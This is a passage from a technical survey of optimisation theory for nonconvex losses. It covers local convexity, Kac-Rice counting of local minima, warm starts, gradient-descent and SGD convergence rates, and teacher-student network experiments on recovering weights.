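Restricted strong convexity can therefore guarantee recovery even when the sample loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of θ*, but it does not guarantee a single minimum. Mei and colleagues point out that if error bounds hold only up to a constant factor, one local minimum could still be twice as accurate as another, so restarting the algorithm would be worthwhile. For sparse robust regression and classification, they proved that the minimum is unique if n is at least a constant times k log² d, the features are bounded,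 and a few other conditions hold.

### Counting local minima when n is proportional to d

Many applications have more observations than parameters, but not by a factor of log d. When n = 5d and both grow, the uniform bound on the Hessian's error, of order √(d log n/n), slowly increases. Even without the logarithm, it would stay constant. In this case, we cannot use uniform convergence to show that the sample loss has the same minima as the population loss.

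Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, instead count the local minima directly, using the Kac-Rice formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a random function. Applied to the gradient of the sample loss, the formula gives the expected number of critical points, and a condition on the Hessian restricts the count to minima. They note that the recommended number of parameters under scaling laws for AI models is roughly proportional to the number of training samples.

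The formula is easy to work out for the running example. At a given θ > 0, it multiplies two quantities:

- The sample gradient, 2θ(θ² − ȳ), is normal with mean 2θ(θ² − 1) and standard deviation 2θ/√n. Its probability density at zero is therefore (√n/(2θ)) φ(√n(θ² − 1)), where φ is the standard normal density.
- If the gradient is zero, then ȳ = θ², and the second derivative is 6θ² − 2ȳ = 4θ².

The product, 2θ√n φ(√n(θ² − 1)), is the expected number of minima per unit of θ. It shrinks with n like

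exp(−n · ½(θ² − 1)²).

The rate ½(θ² − 1)² happens to equal the excess population loss, which is positive everywhere except at the true parameter and its mirror image. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an interval contains a minimum is at most the expected number of minima in it. With 50 observations, the chance of a minimum between 0 and 0.5 is about 6 in 100 million.

With many parameters, the second derivative becomes the determinant of the Hessian, which is much harder to average. The number of places where a minimum could lie also grows exponentially with d, so the expected number of minima can be huge even if a minimum is very unlikely at any one place. Asgari and colleagues group the places by summary properties, such as the distance from θ* and the distribution of the predictions. They derive an upper bound on the expected number of minima in each group for networks with one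 hidden layer, a fixed number of neurons and normally distributed features.

If the bound shrinks exponentially for every group except one, all local minima have nearly the same properties. Asgari and colleagues call this rate trivialisation and proved it for strictly convex losses. Such losses have at most one minimum anyway, but the method also gives that minimum's exact error in the limit. The expected number of minima is informative only when it is small, because a few rare datasets with very many minima can dominate the average. A large expected number therefore does not show that a typical dataset has any spurious minima.

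Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, extended the result to nonconvex losses that depend on the parameters only through x·θ. For robust regression, they showed that if n/d exceeds an explicit constant, all local minima within a chosen distance of θ* have the same estimation error and training loss in the limit. They expect only one such minimum but did not prove it. The theorem requires the population loss to be well behaved throughout this region. Further away, Tukey's loss is nearly flat, and there may be other minima with a clearly higher training loss.

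The constant they proved is far from the threshold they believe is correct. They studied Tukey's loss with cutoff 1, a true parameter of length 1, and noise that is usually about ±0.35 but is ten times larger for 2% of observations. A heuristic calculation puts the threshold at n/d ≈ 5, but the formula in their theorem requires n/d above 1,000 for the same noise.

The heuristic threshold is directly related to local convexity, because the lower end of the predicted Hessian spectrum at the minimum falls to zero as n/d falls towards 5. Montanari and Saeed ran gradient descent on datasets of 10,000 observations and found that the smallest Hessian eigenvalue afterwards closely followed this prediction.

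They also tested whether different starts lead to the same point. With d = 200, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each of 30 datasets, for a range of noise levels and values of n/d. The starts led to the same minimum above the predicted threshold and to very different points below it. Each run continued until the gradient was almost exactly zero, so stopping too early does not explain the difference. However, all the starts had length 1, which put them about 1.4 from θ*, so the experiment did not test starts in the distant flat region.

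These results suggest that the factor log d in the earlier theorem is an artifact of the proof, at least for this kind of regression. The later theorem is the stronger evidence, because its constant does not grow with d. The experiments alone are weak evidence, because log d rises only from 5.3 to 6.9 between d = 200 and d = 1,000, the two dimensions used to compare random starts.

### Why proofs draw fresh data after the warm start

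Many algorithms for nonconvex problems have two stages. The first computes a warm start inside the region where the loss is well behaved, and the second improves it by gradient descent. Proofs often assume that the second stage uses new observations.

This is because the first step of the uniform convergence argument applies only to a point chosen independently of the data, and a warm start computed from the same data is not such a point. Suppose that the running example has n = 100 observations with mean ȳ = 1.1, and that the first stage returns the sample minimiser, √1.1 ≈ 1.049. The sample gradient there is zero, while the population gradient is 0.21. At a point fixed in advance, the sample gradient would equal the population gradient on average, but at the sample minimiser it is zero for every dataset with a positive mean. More gradient steps on the same data would therefore leave the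 error unchanged, whereas a step on fresh data would, on average, move the estimate towards θ*.

With fresh data, the warm start is independent of the new observations, so the proof can skip covering the parameter ball and bounding how fast the Hessian changes. This works for only one step, because the next point depends on the data used in the first. A proof that relies on bounds at single points therefore needs a new batch for every step, as in the theorem of Zhong and colleagues for neural networks. If the error shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step, the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. Splitting 100,000 observations across 20 steps would still leave 5,000 per batch.

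A bound that holds throughout the ball, like the one Fu and colleagues proved for cross-entropy, removes the need for fresh data, so splitting the data is often a convenience for the proof. Splitting increases the error modestly. If each stage gets half of the observations, the final error is about √2 times what it would be if the second stage used them all.

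## What does gradient descent do once it is inside the convex region?

If the loss is strongly convex in a ball around θ*, gradient descent that starts in the ball with a small enough learning rate never leaves it. Each step reduces the distance to θ* by at least a fixed fraction, which depends on how much the curvature varies. Strong convexity is sufficient for this but not necessary. The guarantee is weaker when the gradients are noisy.

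### Why the distance shrinks at every step

Suppose every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between μ > 0 and β throughout the ball. Consider a gradient step from a point θ in the ball with learning rate 1/β.

1. The gradient is zero at θ*, so the gradient at θ is the change that accumulates along the straight line from θ* to θ. That is, ∇L(θ) = H̄(θ − θ*), where H̄ is the average Hessian along the line.
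2. The whole line lies in the ball, so the eigenvalues of H̄ are also between μ and β.
3. The new point θ⁺ therefore satisfies θ⁺ − θ* = (I − H̄/β)(θ − θ*). The eigenvalues of I − H̄/β are between 0 and 1 − μ/β, so

‖θ⁺ − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − μ/β)‖θ − θ*‖.

The new point is closer to θ*, so it is still in the ball and the argument applies again. After t steps, the distance to θ* is at most (1 − μ/β)ᵗ times its initial value. The ratio β/μ is called the condition number. When it is large, reducing the distance tenfold takes at most about 2.3β/μ steps.

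If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, μ is zero and the factor is 1. The distance then never grows, but it may shrink more and more slowly, as it does for ½θ⁴.

In the running example with θ* = 1, the curvature within 0.2 of θ* ranges from 1.84 to 6.64. With a learning rate of 1/6.64 ≈ 0.15, the proof guarantees that each step reduces the distance to θ* to at most 0.72 times its previous value. Starting from θ = 0.8, the distance falls from 0.2 to 0.113, 0.056 and 0.025 in three steps. This is faster than the guaranteed rate because the proof assumes the lowest curvature throughout. The guarantee requires a small enough learning rate. The curvature at θ* is 4, so with a learning rate above 0.5, each step overshoots θ* and lands farther away, no matter how close to θ* it starts.

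*Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* applies the argument to the loss ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖², whose minimisers give the best rank-one approximation to a matrix M. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the two largest eigenvalues of M. Within (λ₁ − λ₂)/(15√λ₁) of a minimiser, the curvature is between (λ₁ − λ₂)/4 and 4.5λ₁, so each step multiplies the distance to the minimiser by at most 1 − (λ₁ − λ₂)/(18λ₁). If λ₂ is zero, a tenfold reduction takes at most about 40 steps. If λ₂ is 90% of λ₁, the bound rises to about 410 steps, and the radius of the region is ten times smaller.

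### Convergence on a finite sample

On a fixed dataset, the gradient vanishes at the sample minimiser θ̂ instead of at θ*. The same proof shows that gradient descent converges to θ̂, provided the sample loss is strongly convex in the ball. If θ̂ is at distance δ from θ*, it is enough to start at least 2δ inside the edge, because every later point is then also in the ball. After t steps,

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − μ/β)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ̂‖ + δ.

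More steps reduce only the first term. With 100 observations in the running example, δ is typically about 0.05. If gradient descent starts about 0.2 away and each step multiplies the first term by 0.72, that term falls below δ after about five steps, so further steps gain little.

For their sigmoid network with cross-entropy loss, Fu and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the sample minimiser at this kind of rate, and that δ is of order √(d log n/n). In experiments with a three-neuron teacher, they also ran gradient descent from 20 random starts on each of 50 datasets. Once the sample was large enough, the runs on a given dataset usually ended at the same point.

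### Stochastic gradients

For coarse data, Kalavasis and colleagues use SGD with a random gradient g whose average is ∇L(θ). Their recipe has three ingredients:

- information preservation with constant α within distance R₁ of θ*;
- a convex loss within distance R₂ of θ*;
- a bound G² on the average of ‖g‖².

If projected stochastic gradient descent starts within the smaller of the two radii, it reaches an expected squared error of ε² in about G²/(α⁴ε²) steps. "Projected" means that whenever a step leaves a chosen ball, the algorithm moves to the nearest point in the ball.

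To see what each ingredient contributes, expand the squared distance after one step with learning rate η:

‖θ − ηg − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η g·(θ − θ*) + η²‖g‖².

A convex function lies above its tangents, so the average of g·(θ − θ*) is at least the excess loss L(θ) − L(θ*). The last term averages at most η²G². Adding up T steps from a start at distance D shows that the average of the iterates has expected excess loss of at most

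D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

which equals DG/√T for the best choice of η. So convexity and the gradient bound together guarantee a low loss. Information preservation turns this into closeness to θ*, because the excess loss is at least 2α² times the squared distance.

This calculation gives D²G²/(4α⁴ε⁴) steps, so reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many. Restarting the algorithm reduces the number of steps. Once the excess loss has fallen to e, quadratic growth implies that the current point is within √(e/(2α²)) of θ*. The algorithm can then restart from that point with a smaller learning rate and halve the excess loss in about 2G²/(α²e) steps. This number doubles from one stage to the next, so the last stages account for most of the total, which is proportional to G²/(α⁴ε²). Reducing the error tenfold then takes only 100 times as many steps. Kalavasis and colleagues' version takes more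 steps, by a factor of a cubed logarithm, and succeeds with probability 99%. To raise the probability, they run it several times and choose an output that is close to more than half of the others.

In the occupation model, one worker is enough to compute g. Given the worker's features x and income y, the algorithm draws potential incomes z that are consistent with y under the current candidate W:

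1. Choose which occupation paid y, with the probabilities that W implies.
2. Draw the other incomes from their normal distributions, restricted to values below y.

Then g = x(xᵀW − zᵀ). At W = W*, the drawn incomes have the same distribution as the true ones, so g averages to zero. The bound G² is proportional to the number of features d, so the number of steps is also proportional to d. Each step uses a new worker, so the sample size equals the number of steps.

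Large cells can make G² infinite. In their later work on coarse normal means, Kalavasis and colleagues found that gradient noise grows with the radius of the cells, which is unbounded in some partitions. They solved this by first reducing the problem to one with bounded cells.

### Why the algorithm needs projection

Exact gradient steps in a strongly convex ball always move closer to θ*, but noisy steps can move away from it. In the running example, even a step that starts at θ* = 1 has a 1.7% chance of leaving the convex region if it uses a single observation and a learning rate of 0.1. Outside the region, the inequality between the gradient and the excess loss may fail, and so may the bound G².

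Projection prevents this, and it never increases the distance to θ* as long as the ball contains θ*. Because θ* is unknown, Kalavasis and colleagues centre the ball on the warm start. For the occupation model, they set the radius to a quarter of the smallest of R₁, R₂ and 1, and require the warm start to be within this distance of W*. Every point in the ball is then within R₁/2 and R₂/2 of W*. If the warm start is farther from W*, the ball may exclude W*, in which case the algorithm cannot recover it.

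Without projection, the known guarantees hold only with some probability. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) shows that, near a minimum with a positive definite Hessian, the algorithm behaves well with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen δ, if it starts close enough and its learning rate starts small and decreases suitably. *A Local Convergence Theory for the Stochastic Gradient Descent Method* (2022) allows a continuum of minima and proves that the iterates stay nearby with positive probability.

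### Convergence without convexity

The contraction proof uses the Hessian only through its average along the line to θ*. Negative curvature at the current point is therefore harmless if there is enough positive curvature on the way. In the running example, the average curvature between θ and 1 is 2θ(θ + 1). At θ = 0.3 the curvature is −1.46 but the average is 0.78. A gradient step multiplies the distance to 1 by exactly

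1 − 2ηθ(θ + 1),

so with learning rate η = 0.1 the first step moves from 0.3 to about 0.355.

| Step | θ | Curvature at θ | Factor by which the next step multiplies the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | −1.46 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.355 | −1.25 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.560 | −0.12 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.637 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.928 | 3.17 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 3.92 | 0.60 |

The iterates enter the convex region at the fifth step, having moved closer to 1 at every step before that.

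One-point strong convexity, the condition that fails near the global minima of larger students, extends this to many dimensions. In symbols, for some m > 0 and every θ in a ball around θ*,

∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ m‖θ − θ*‖².

Suppose also that the length of the gradient is at most β‖θ − θ*‖. Expanding the square as before, but without noise, gives

‖θ⁺ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηm + η²β²)‖θ − θ*‖².

With learning rate η = m/β², the factor is 1 − m²/β², so the distance again shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. The running example satisfies the condition on any interval of θ that stays above some positive number. Safran and colleagues also give a version that uses the Hessian at θ instead of the gradient. This version is stricter because in one dimension it is ordinary strong convexity, which the running example fails to satisfy at θ = 0.3.

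The rate can be much slower than under strong convexity. If β/m is 100, the bound for a tenfold reduction is about 46,000 steps, compared with 230 for a strongly convex loss with condition number 100. In *Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality*, Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues (2022) proved that no method using only losses and gradients has a better worst case under these two conditions if it takes fewer steps than there are parameters. Gradient descent can converge much faster than the worst case on an individual loss. For the ball of radius 0.7 around θ* = 1, the guaranteed reduction at the theorem's learning rate of 0.009 is less than 0.4% per step, but the first step in the table achieves 8%.

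Some condition of this kind is unavoidable if every step is to shrink the distance. Suppose a gradient step multiplies the distance by at most q < 1. Expanding the square and rearranging gives

∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ ((1 − q²)/(2η))‖θ − θ*‖²,

which is one-point strong convexity. *New Analysis of Linear Convergence of Gradient-type Methods* (2016) develops a similar equivalence, in which convergence at a fixed rate depends on how well the downhill direction matches the direction to a minimiser.

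Guille-Escuret and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that the gradients along the training path satisfied both of their conditions. This is evidence that training can behave as the theory describes even when the loss is nonconvex. But they checked only the points that training visited, and they measured distance to a local minimum because there is no known true parameter.

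Gauss-Newton methods do not need convexity either. They approximate the model's predictions by a linear function of the parameters and minimise the squared error of that approximation exactly. This step is well defined if the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the predictions, has full rank. In the running example, the Jacobian is 2θ, and the method goes from 0.3 to 1.817, 1.184, 1.014 and 1.0001. Newton's method, started at the same point, goes to −0.074 and then 0.0008, converging to the local maximum at 0.

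In *Convexity Not Required*, Forneron and Zhong (2023) found the same contrast in a time-series model whose loss has positive, negative and zero curvature at different parameters. Their theorem requires more than a full-rank Jacobian for convergence from any starting point. Its condition involves the product of the Jacobian at θ, a weighting matrix, and the average Jacobian between θ and the minimiser, which one version requires to be bounded away from singular everywhere. In the running example, this product is 2θ(θ + 1), the same quantity that determines the progress of gradient descent. It is zero at the other two critical points, 0 and −1, so the condition holds only on part of the line.

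### Low loss before recovery

The contraction factor describes how fast the error shrinks in the slowest direction, but the loss mostly reflects error in the faster directions. Near θ*, the loss is approximately quadratic. Under gradient flow, the error along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt) and contributes ½λ times its square to the loss. Error in a direction with a small eigenvalue therefore adds little to the loss and takes a long time to correct.

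Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.001 in a second, and the initial error is 1 in each. By time t = 5 the excess loss has fallen by 99.9%, but the error in the second direction is still 0.995. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes until t ≈ 2,300.

In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) studied this effect by training both layers of networks with one hidden layer. They copied a random teacher's weights to a student of the same size, added noise to the copy and trained the student. With no activation function, the loss fell quickly at first and then at the rate set by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

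They also calculated the Hessian spectrum at the teacher for two nonlinear activations:

- With a quadratic activation, some eigenvalues are exactly zero. For 10 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, this is true of 45 out of 110. Errors in those directions never shrink, although to second order they don't affect the loss.
- With the error function, an S-shaped activation, they found no zero eigenvalues. But only as many eigenvalues as there are hidden neurons stay away from zero. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, that would be 100 out of 10,100.

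In both cases the cluster of small eigenvalues moves closer to zero as the network grows. With the quadratic activation the largest eigenvalue also grows, which requires a smaller learning rate and further slows convergence along the other directions.

Similar teacher neurons have the same effect. For two ReLU neurons of length 1 at right angles, with fixed outgoing weights, the eigenvalues at the teacher range from 0.091 to 0.909, and gradient descent takes about 20 steps to reduce the slowest error tenfold. At an angle of 10°, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.00014 and the largest is about 1, so the same reduction takes about 16,000 steps. Long before then, the student has learned the sum of the two neurons and has a very low loss, but it hasn't yet separated them correctly.

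The maximum likelihood estimate is also least precise in these slow directions, where its error is about 1/√(nλ) for n observations in a well-specified model. For λ = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this error is 0.32. Gradient flow reduces an initial error of 1 to 0.32 by t ≈ 1,150, and running it much longer mainly fits the noise in that direction.

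## Does gradient descent reach the convex region from an ordinary start?

Whether gradient descent reaches the convex region depends on the model, and knowing that the region exists is little help in predicting this. In the running example, gradient flow reaches 1 or −1, which both give the right distribution, from every start except 0, including the 44% of standard normal starts where the loss has negative curvature. In the occupation model, the known guarantees rely on a separate algorithm to find a warm start. Student networks with random starts sometimes succeed, at a rate that depends on their size and on the teacher.

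### Building a warm start from averages

Zhong and colleagues proved that the loss has positive curvature near a same-size teacher, and also showed how to compute a starting point in that region. Their method, tensor initialisation, estimates the teacher's weights from averages of the data when the inputs are standard normal. The steps are easiest to follow for squared ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z)², with k teacher neurons whose outgoing weights vᵢ are 1 or −1.

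1. Average y(xxᵀ − I) over the data. For normal inputs the result is Σ vᵢ wᵢ*wᵢ*ᵀ. This d × d matrix has only k nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span the same k-dimensional space as the teacher's weight vectors.
2. Find the individual directions within that space. The matrix from step 1 is not enough, because for two perpendicular neurons of length 1 with v₁ = v₂ = 1 it is the same for every perpendicular pair in the plane. A third-order average separates them. For a unit vector u, the average of y((u·x)³ − 3u·x) is 0.80 Σ vᵢ(wᵢ*·u)³/‖wᵢ*‖. For the perpendicular pair, this is 0.80 if u points along either neuron and 0.56 if it points halfway between them. In general, the third-order averages form a k × k × k array, or tensor. Splitting it into one term per neuron gives each direction up to its sign.
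3. Find the lengths and signs. Once the directions are known, the matrix from step 1 is a sum of known matrices with unknown coefficients vᵢ‖wᵢ*‖². Solving for the coefficients gives vᵢ and the length of wᵢ*. The average of yx is 0.80 Σ vᵢ‖wᵢ*‖wᵢ*, which settles the sign of each direction.
4. Run gradient descent from the resulting weights.

Step 1 reduces the data needed by shrinking the third-order array from d³ entries to k³, or from a billion to a thousand for d = 1,000 and k = 10. Zhong and colleagues report that an earlier tensor method needed samples in proportion to d³/ε² to reach accuracy ε. Their method needs samples in proportion to d log(1/ε), times a factor that depends on k and on how well conditioned the teacher is. The dependence on ε improves because the averages only have to be accurate enough to put the starting point in the convex region. From there, gradient descent reduces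 the error by a fixed fraction at every step.

The method requires knowing the input distribution, because the formulas for the averages fail for other distributions. The formulas also depend on the activation. For ordinary ReLU, the third-order average is zero, so the method needs a fourth-order one instead. The complete guarantee, from estimating the averages to recovering the weights, covers activations that are smooth enough and scale like a power of z, such as squared ReLU.

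### The cost of the search in the occupation model

A similar idea provides a warm start when an analyst sees only each worker's highest potential income. If a direction is perpendicular to all k parameter vectors, a worker's features in that direction are independent of income. The variance therefore stays equal across all such directions when the analyst weights workers by a function of their income. The analyst can then find the space that contains the vectors from the directions in which the weighted variance differs.

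Within that space, Gaitonde and Mossel's algorithm searches by brute force for one vector at a time. The number of points in a k-dimensional grid with spacing ε is proportional to (1/ε)^k, so with ten occupations (k = 10), halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 1,024. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this growth by running the search only until it reaches the convex region, whose guaranteed radius does not depend on the final accuracy. They then switch to SGD, which needs only about four times as much data to halve the final error.

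The total running time is a polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, plus a term (k log k)^O(k) for the search. Even if the exponent were exactly k, this term would be about 4 × 10¹³ for ten occupations and 4 × 10³⁵ for twenty. The true exponent is larger because it includes the very large constants in the guaranteed radius. The search therefore dominates the running time unless k is very small. Whether gradient descent alone could solve the problem in polynomial time is an open question.

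### Why no guarantee can cover every model

Fotakis and colleagues showed that fitting a normal mean to coarse data with arbitrary nonconvex cells is NP-hard. Under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such problem, so gradient descent with random restarts must fail on some of them or take more than polynomial time.

Zhong and colleagues note that training a neural network with one hidden layer is NP-complete in general. They also cite Shamir's result that neither well-behaved inputs nor a well-behaved target is enough on its own to guarantee that gradient-based methods learn the target.

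These are worst-case results. The occupation model also has nonconvex cells, and it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of occupations is fixed. But any proof that gradient descent finds the true parameter must use a specific property of the model, such as normal inputs or linearly independent neurons.

### Random starts for student networks

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, measured how often gradient descent succeeds from a random start. Their teacher has perpendicular ReLU neurons of length 1, and all outgoing weights are fixed at 1. When the student has as many neurons as the teacher, every eigenvalue of the Hessian at the teacher is at least 0.091.

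When the inputs are normally distributed, the gradient of the population loss depends on the weights only through the inner products among the student's and teacher's weight vectors. Huang and colleagues therefore followed gradient flow by solving equations for these inner products, without training networks on data. They did this from 10,000 random starts for each student size. The table shows where the runs ended for a teacher with 17 neurons. An anti-aligned neuron points roughly away from the teacher neuron it should match.

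| Anti-aligned neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The paper's comparison of optimisers gives different success rates for plain gradient descent with the larger students, 64.18% with 18 neurons and 77.50% with 19. An appendix gives a third figure for 18 neurons, 57.50%. Chance cannot explain these gaps, because the standard error with 10,000 runs is at most half a percentage point. Huang and colleagues do not explain them. The loss threshold or stopping time may have differed, which could matter because larger students approach zero loss slowly. For 19 neurons, two other results support the higher figure. The histogram of final losses is concentrated near zero,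 and training the outgoing weights as well gives a success rate of 99.48%. In every set of figures, the larger students succeed far more often than the same-size student.

Success also becomes rarer as the teacher grows:

| Teacher neurons | Success, same-size student | Success, one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 66% | 97% |
| 12 | 45% | 91% |
| 14 | 28% | 81% |
| 16 | 17% | 65% |
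| 19 | 7% | 44% |

In this setting, local convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for gradient descent to succeed from a random start. When the student is the same size as the teacher, the loss has convex regions, but gradient descent usually doesn't reach them, at least for teachers with 12 or more neurons. With 17 neurons there are 17!, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁴, reordered copies of the teacher, each with a convex region around it, and 87% of runs still end elsewhere. Larger students have negative curvature arbitrarily close to their global minima, yet gradient descent usually reaches one of those minima when there are enough extra neurons.

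Restarting can make up for a low success rate. If each run has a 13% chance of success, 33 independent starts give a 99% chance of at least one success. With 20 neurons, the success rate is 5% per run, and reaching the same 99% chance takes 86 starts.

### How anti-aligned neurons trap the student

The traps depend on a property of ReLU:

max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z.

Suppose one student neuron points exactly opposite to its teacher neuron e₁, and the other 16 match their teacher neurons. The student's output is then wrong by x₁, which gives a loss of 0.5. Adding e₁/8 to the weights of each of the other neurons supplies most of the missing x₁. About half of them are active on a typical input, so together they add about 8 × x₁/8 = x₁. This reduces the loss to 0.033, and further small adjustments reduce it a little more.

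After that, the anti-aligned neuron cannot easily reverse direction, because the other neurons are compensating for it and shrinking or turning it slightly would raise the loss. Huang and colleagues attribute the stability of the local minima to this compensation. As the number of anti-aligned neurons grows, they require more compensation, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

The remaining error comes from variation in how many of the other neurons are active, and is roughly 1/(2(M − 1)) for M neurons. Compensation therefore works better in wider networks, which may be why wide same-size students fail so often. A wide student also has more neurons that can go wrong, but this does not fully explain the trend. If each neuron failed independently at the rate implied by the 17-neuron result, an eight-neuron student would succeed in 38% of runs, but it actually succeeds in 86%.

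The choice of activation matters for the same reason. Huang and colleagues found anti-aligned neurons with leaky ReLU but not in a few runs with the error function. The error function is odd, so reversing a neuron reverses its output. Unlike with leaky ReLU, the resulting mismatch is not a linear function that the other neurons can easily supply.

An extra neuron destabilises the simplest traps. Safran and colleagues had proved that, under a condition on the neurons' lengths, splitting one neuron in two at a non-global minimum creates a direction of negative curvature. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding small random perturbations to the weights at such minima. The same-size student returned to the minimum, while the larger student moved away. None of their runs with 18 neurons ended with a single anti-aligned neuron. Traps with two or more anti-aligned neurons still occurred, but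 in new arrangements that involve the extra neuron.

### Search and contraction in single-index models

Random starts are easier to analyse in a single-index model, y = φ(x·θ*), where the output depends on the input x only through its component along a hidden unit vector θ*. The student has its own unit vector θ, and the overlap ρ = θ·θ* measures its progress. Training has a slow search phase while ρ is near zero and a fast contraction phase once θ is close to θ*.

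For φ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and normal inputs, the population loss is 1 − ρ² = sin²α, where α is the angle between θ and θ* and ρ = cos α is their overlap. Its smallest curvature on the sphere of possible directions is 2 cos 2α, so the loss is convex within 45° of θ* in every dimension. This region is large compared with those in most theorems, but in 100 dimensions a random start falls in it with probability below 10⁻¹⁵, because two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. The overlap at the start is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000.

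Gradient flow must first increase this small overlap. If φ is the Hermite polynomial of degree s, scaled to have variance 1, the population loss is 1 − ρˢ and

dρ/dt = s ρˢ⁻¹ (1 − ρ²).

For s = 1, the overlap ρ grows at a steady rate from the start. For s = 2 it grows exponentially, and for s = 3 its initial speed is proportional to ρ², which is tiny when ρ is small. Growing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 0.5 units of time for s = 1, 2 for s = 2, and 33 for s = 3. For a general φ, the early speed is determined by the information exponent, which is the lowest degree s ≥ 1 in the Hermite expansion of φ.

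Dai and Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, analysed both phases for two stacked single-index models. The input is d patches of d numbers each. The first layer applies the same hidden direction to every patch, and the second combines the d results using another hidden direction. SGD trains both layers at once.

Let ρ and χ be the overlaps of the two layers. Near the start they approximately follow

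dρ/dt = aχ and dχ/dt = aρ

for a positive constant a, if the two layers learn at the same speed. Neither layer can make progress until the other has some overlap. The sum of the overlaps grows in size like e^(at) while their difference shrinks like e^(−at), so the two layers end up learning together. Growing from 1/√d to a constant takes time of order log d.

The first layer's outputs are not normally distributed, which complicates the search. The resulting error can initially be as large as the signal, so the proof needs a sharper bound on the error until the overlaps reach about d^(−1/4), after which the signal dominates. For d = 10,000, the sharper bound is needed while the overlaps grow from 0.01 to 0.1.

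The theorem gives separate sample sizes for the two phases:

- The search takes of order d log² d samples, with a learning rate proportional to 1/(d log d).
- Bringing both overlaps to at least 1 − ε then takes of order d log(1/ε) more, with a learning rate proportional to 1/d.

If we ignore the unknown constants, the search takes about 48,000 samples for d = 1,000, and each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 2,300.

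In the second phase, the parameters enter a cap around the truth whose size does not shrink with d. Dai and Bruna prove that the loss is strongly convex there, much as is done for other models. They take the curvature at the truth in a simplified version of the model with normal features, then subtract one term for the distance from the truth and another for the features' departure from normality. Inside the cap, the distance to the truth shrinks exponentially.

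The most restrictive conditions come from the search phase. The activation's average slope must be nonzero, which makes the information exponent 1. No entry of either hidden direction may be large, so that the first layer's outputs behave almost like normal variables when the second layer sums them. Each step also uses a new normal input. When the information exponent exceeds 1, the error outweighs the signal at the start, and SGD failed to learn in Dai and Bruna's simulations.

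### Experiments on recovering teacher weights

How the teacher's neurons are arranged also affects the success rate. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained students on teachers with 2 to 16 hidden neurons and 2 to 16 inputs. The students learned all their weights and biases, and a run counted as a success if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. There were three types of teacher:

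- spread-out teachers, whose weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, with half of the outgoing weights equal to 1 and half to −1;
- standard teachers, with random directions and signs and no biases;
- bunched teachers, whose weight vectors all lie in a narrow cone and whose outgoing weights are all 1.

In almost every setting, students of spread-out teachers succeeded most often and students of bunched teachers least often. The results were similar for ReLU, tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU). Students succeeded less often with more teacher neurons and more often with more inputs.

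Bunched teachers also have little curvature at the true parameter because their neurons are so similar, but many of the failures happened far from that parameter. A ReLU neuron with a bias switches on at a boundary in the input space, and training can push that boundary beyond all the data. The neuron is then either inactive on every example and stops learning, or active on every example and becomes linear. This happened less often with spread-out teachers, although more of their students got stuck at local minima with all boundaries still within the data. When Sandbrink and colleagues spread out only the directions or only the signs, the success rate was only slightly higher than with bunched teachers.

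With a higher learning rate for the outgoing weights and a lower one for the hidden biases, fewer neurons left the range of the data and more students succeeded. Changing the learning rates does not alter the loss or its convex region, so the success rate from a random start depends on the optimiser's path as well as on the shape of the loss.

Other experiments recover the weights of networks trained on real data by querying them. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, used teachers with one hidden layer, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They built on an earlier method called Expand-and-Cluster:

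1. Query the teacher on many inputs and record its outputs.
2. Train several students with four times as many hidden neurons as the teacher to reproduce those outputs.
3. Group similar neurons across the students, discard those that do not recur, and merge each remaining group into one neuron.
4. Fine-tune the resulting network, which is now the same size as the teacher, on the queries.

This procedure searches with a larger student because extra neurons help the search, then switches to a same-size network for the final steps because extra neurons would slow convergence there.

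Whether the method worked depended on the choice of queries. With the 60,000 MNIST training images as queries, it had worked for up to 256 hidden neurons but failed for 512 (about 407,000 parameters). The students' mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴ on the queries but about 5 on images of clothing. The average cosine distance between the recovered and true weight vectors was 0.72, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

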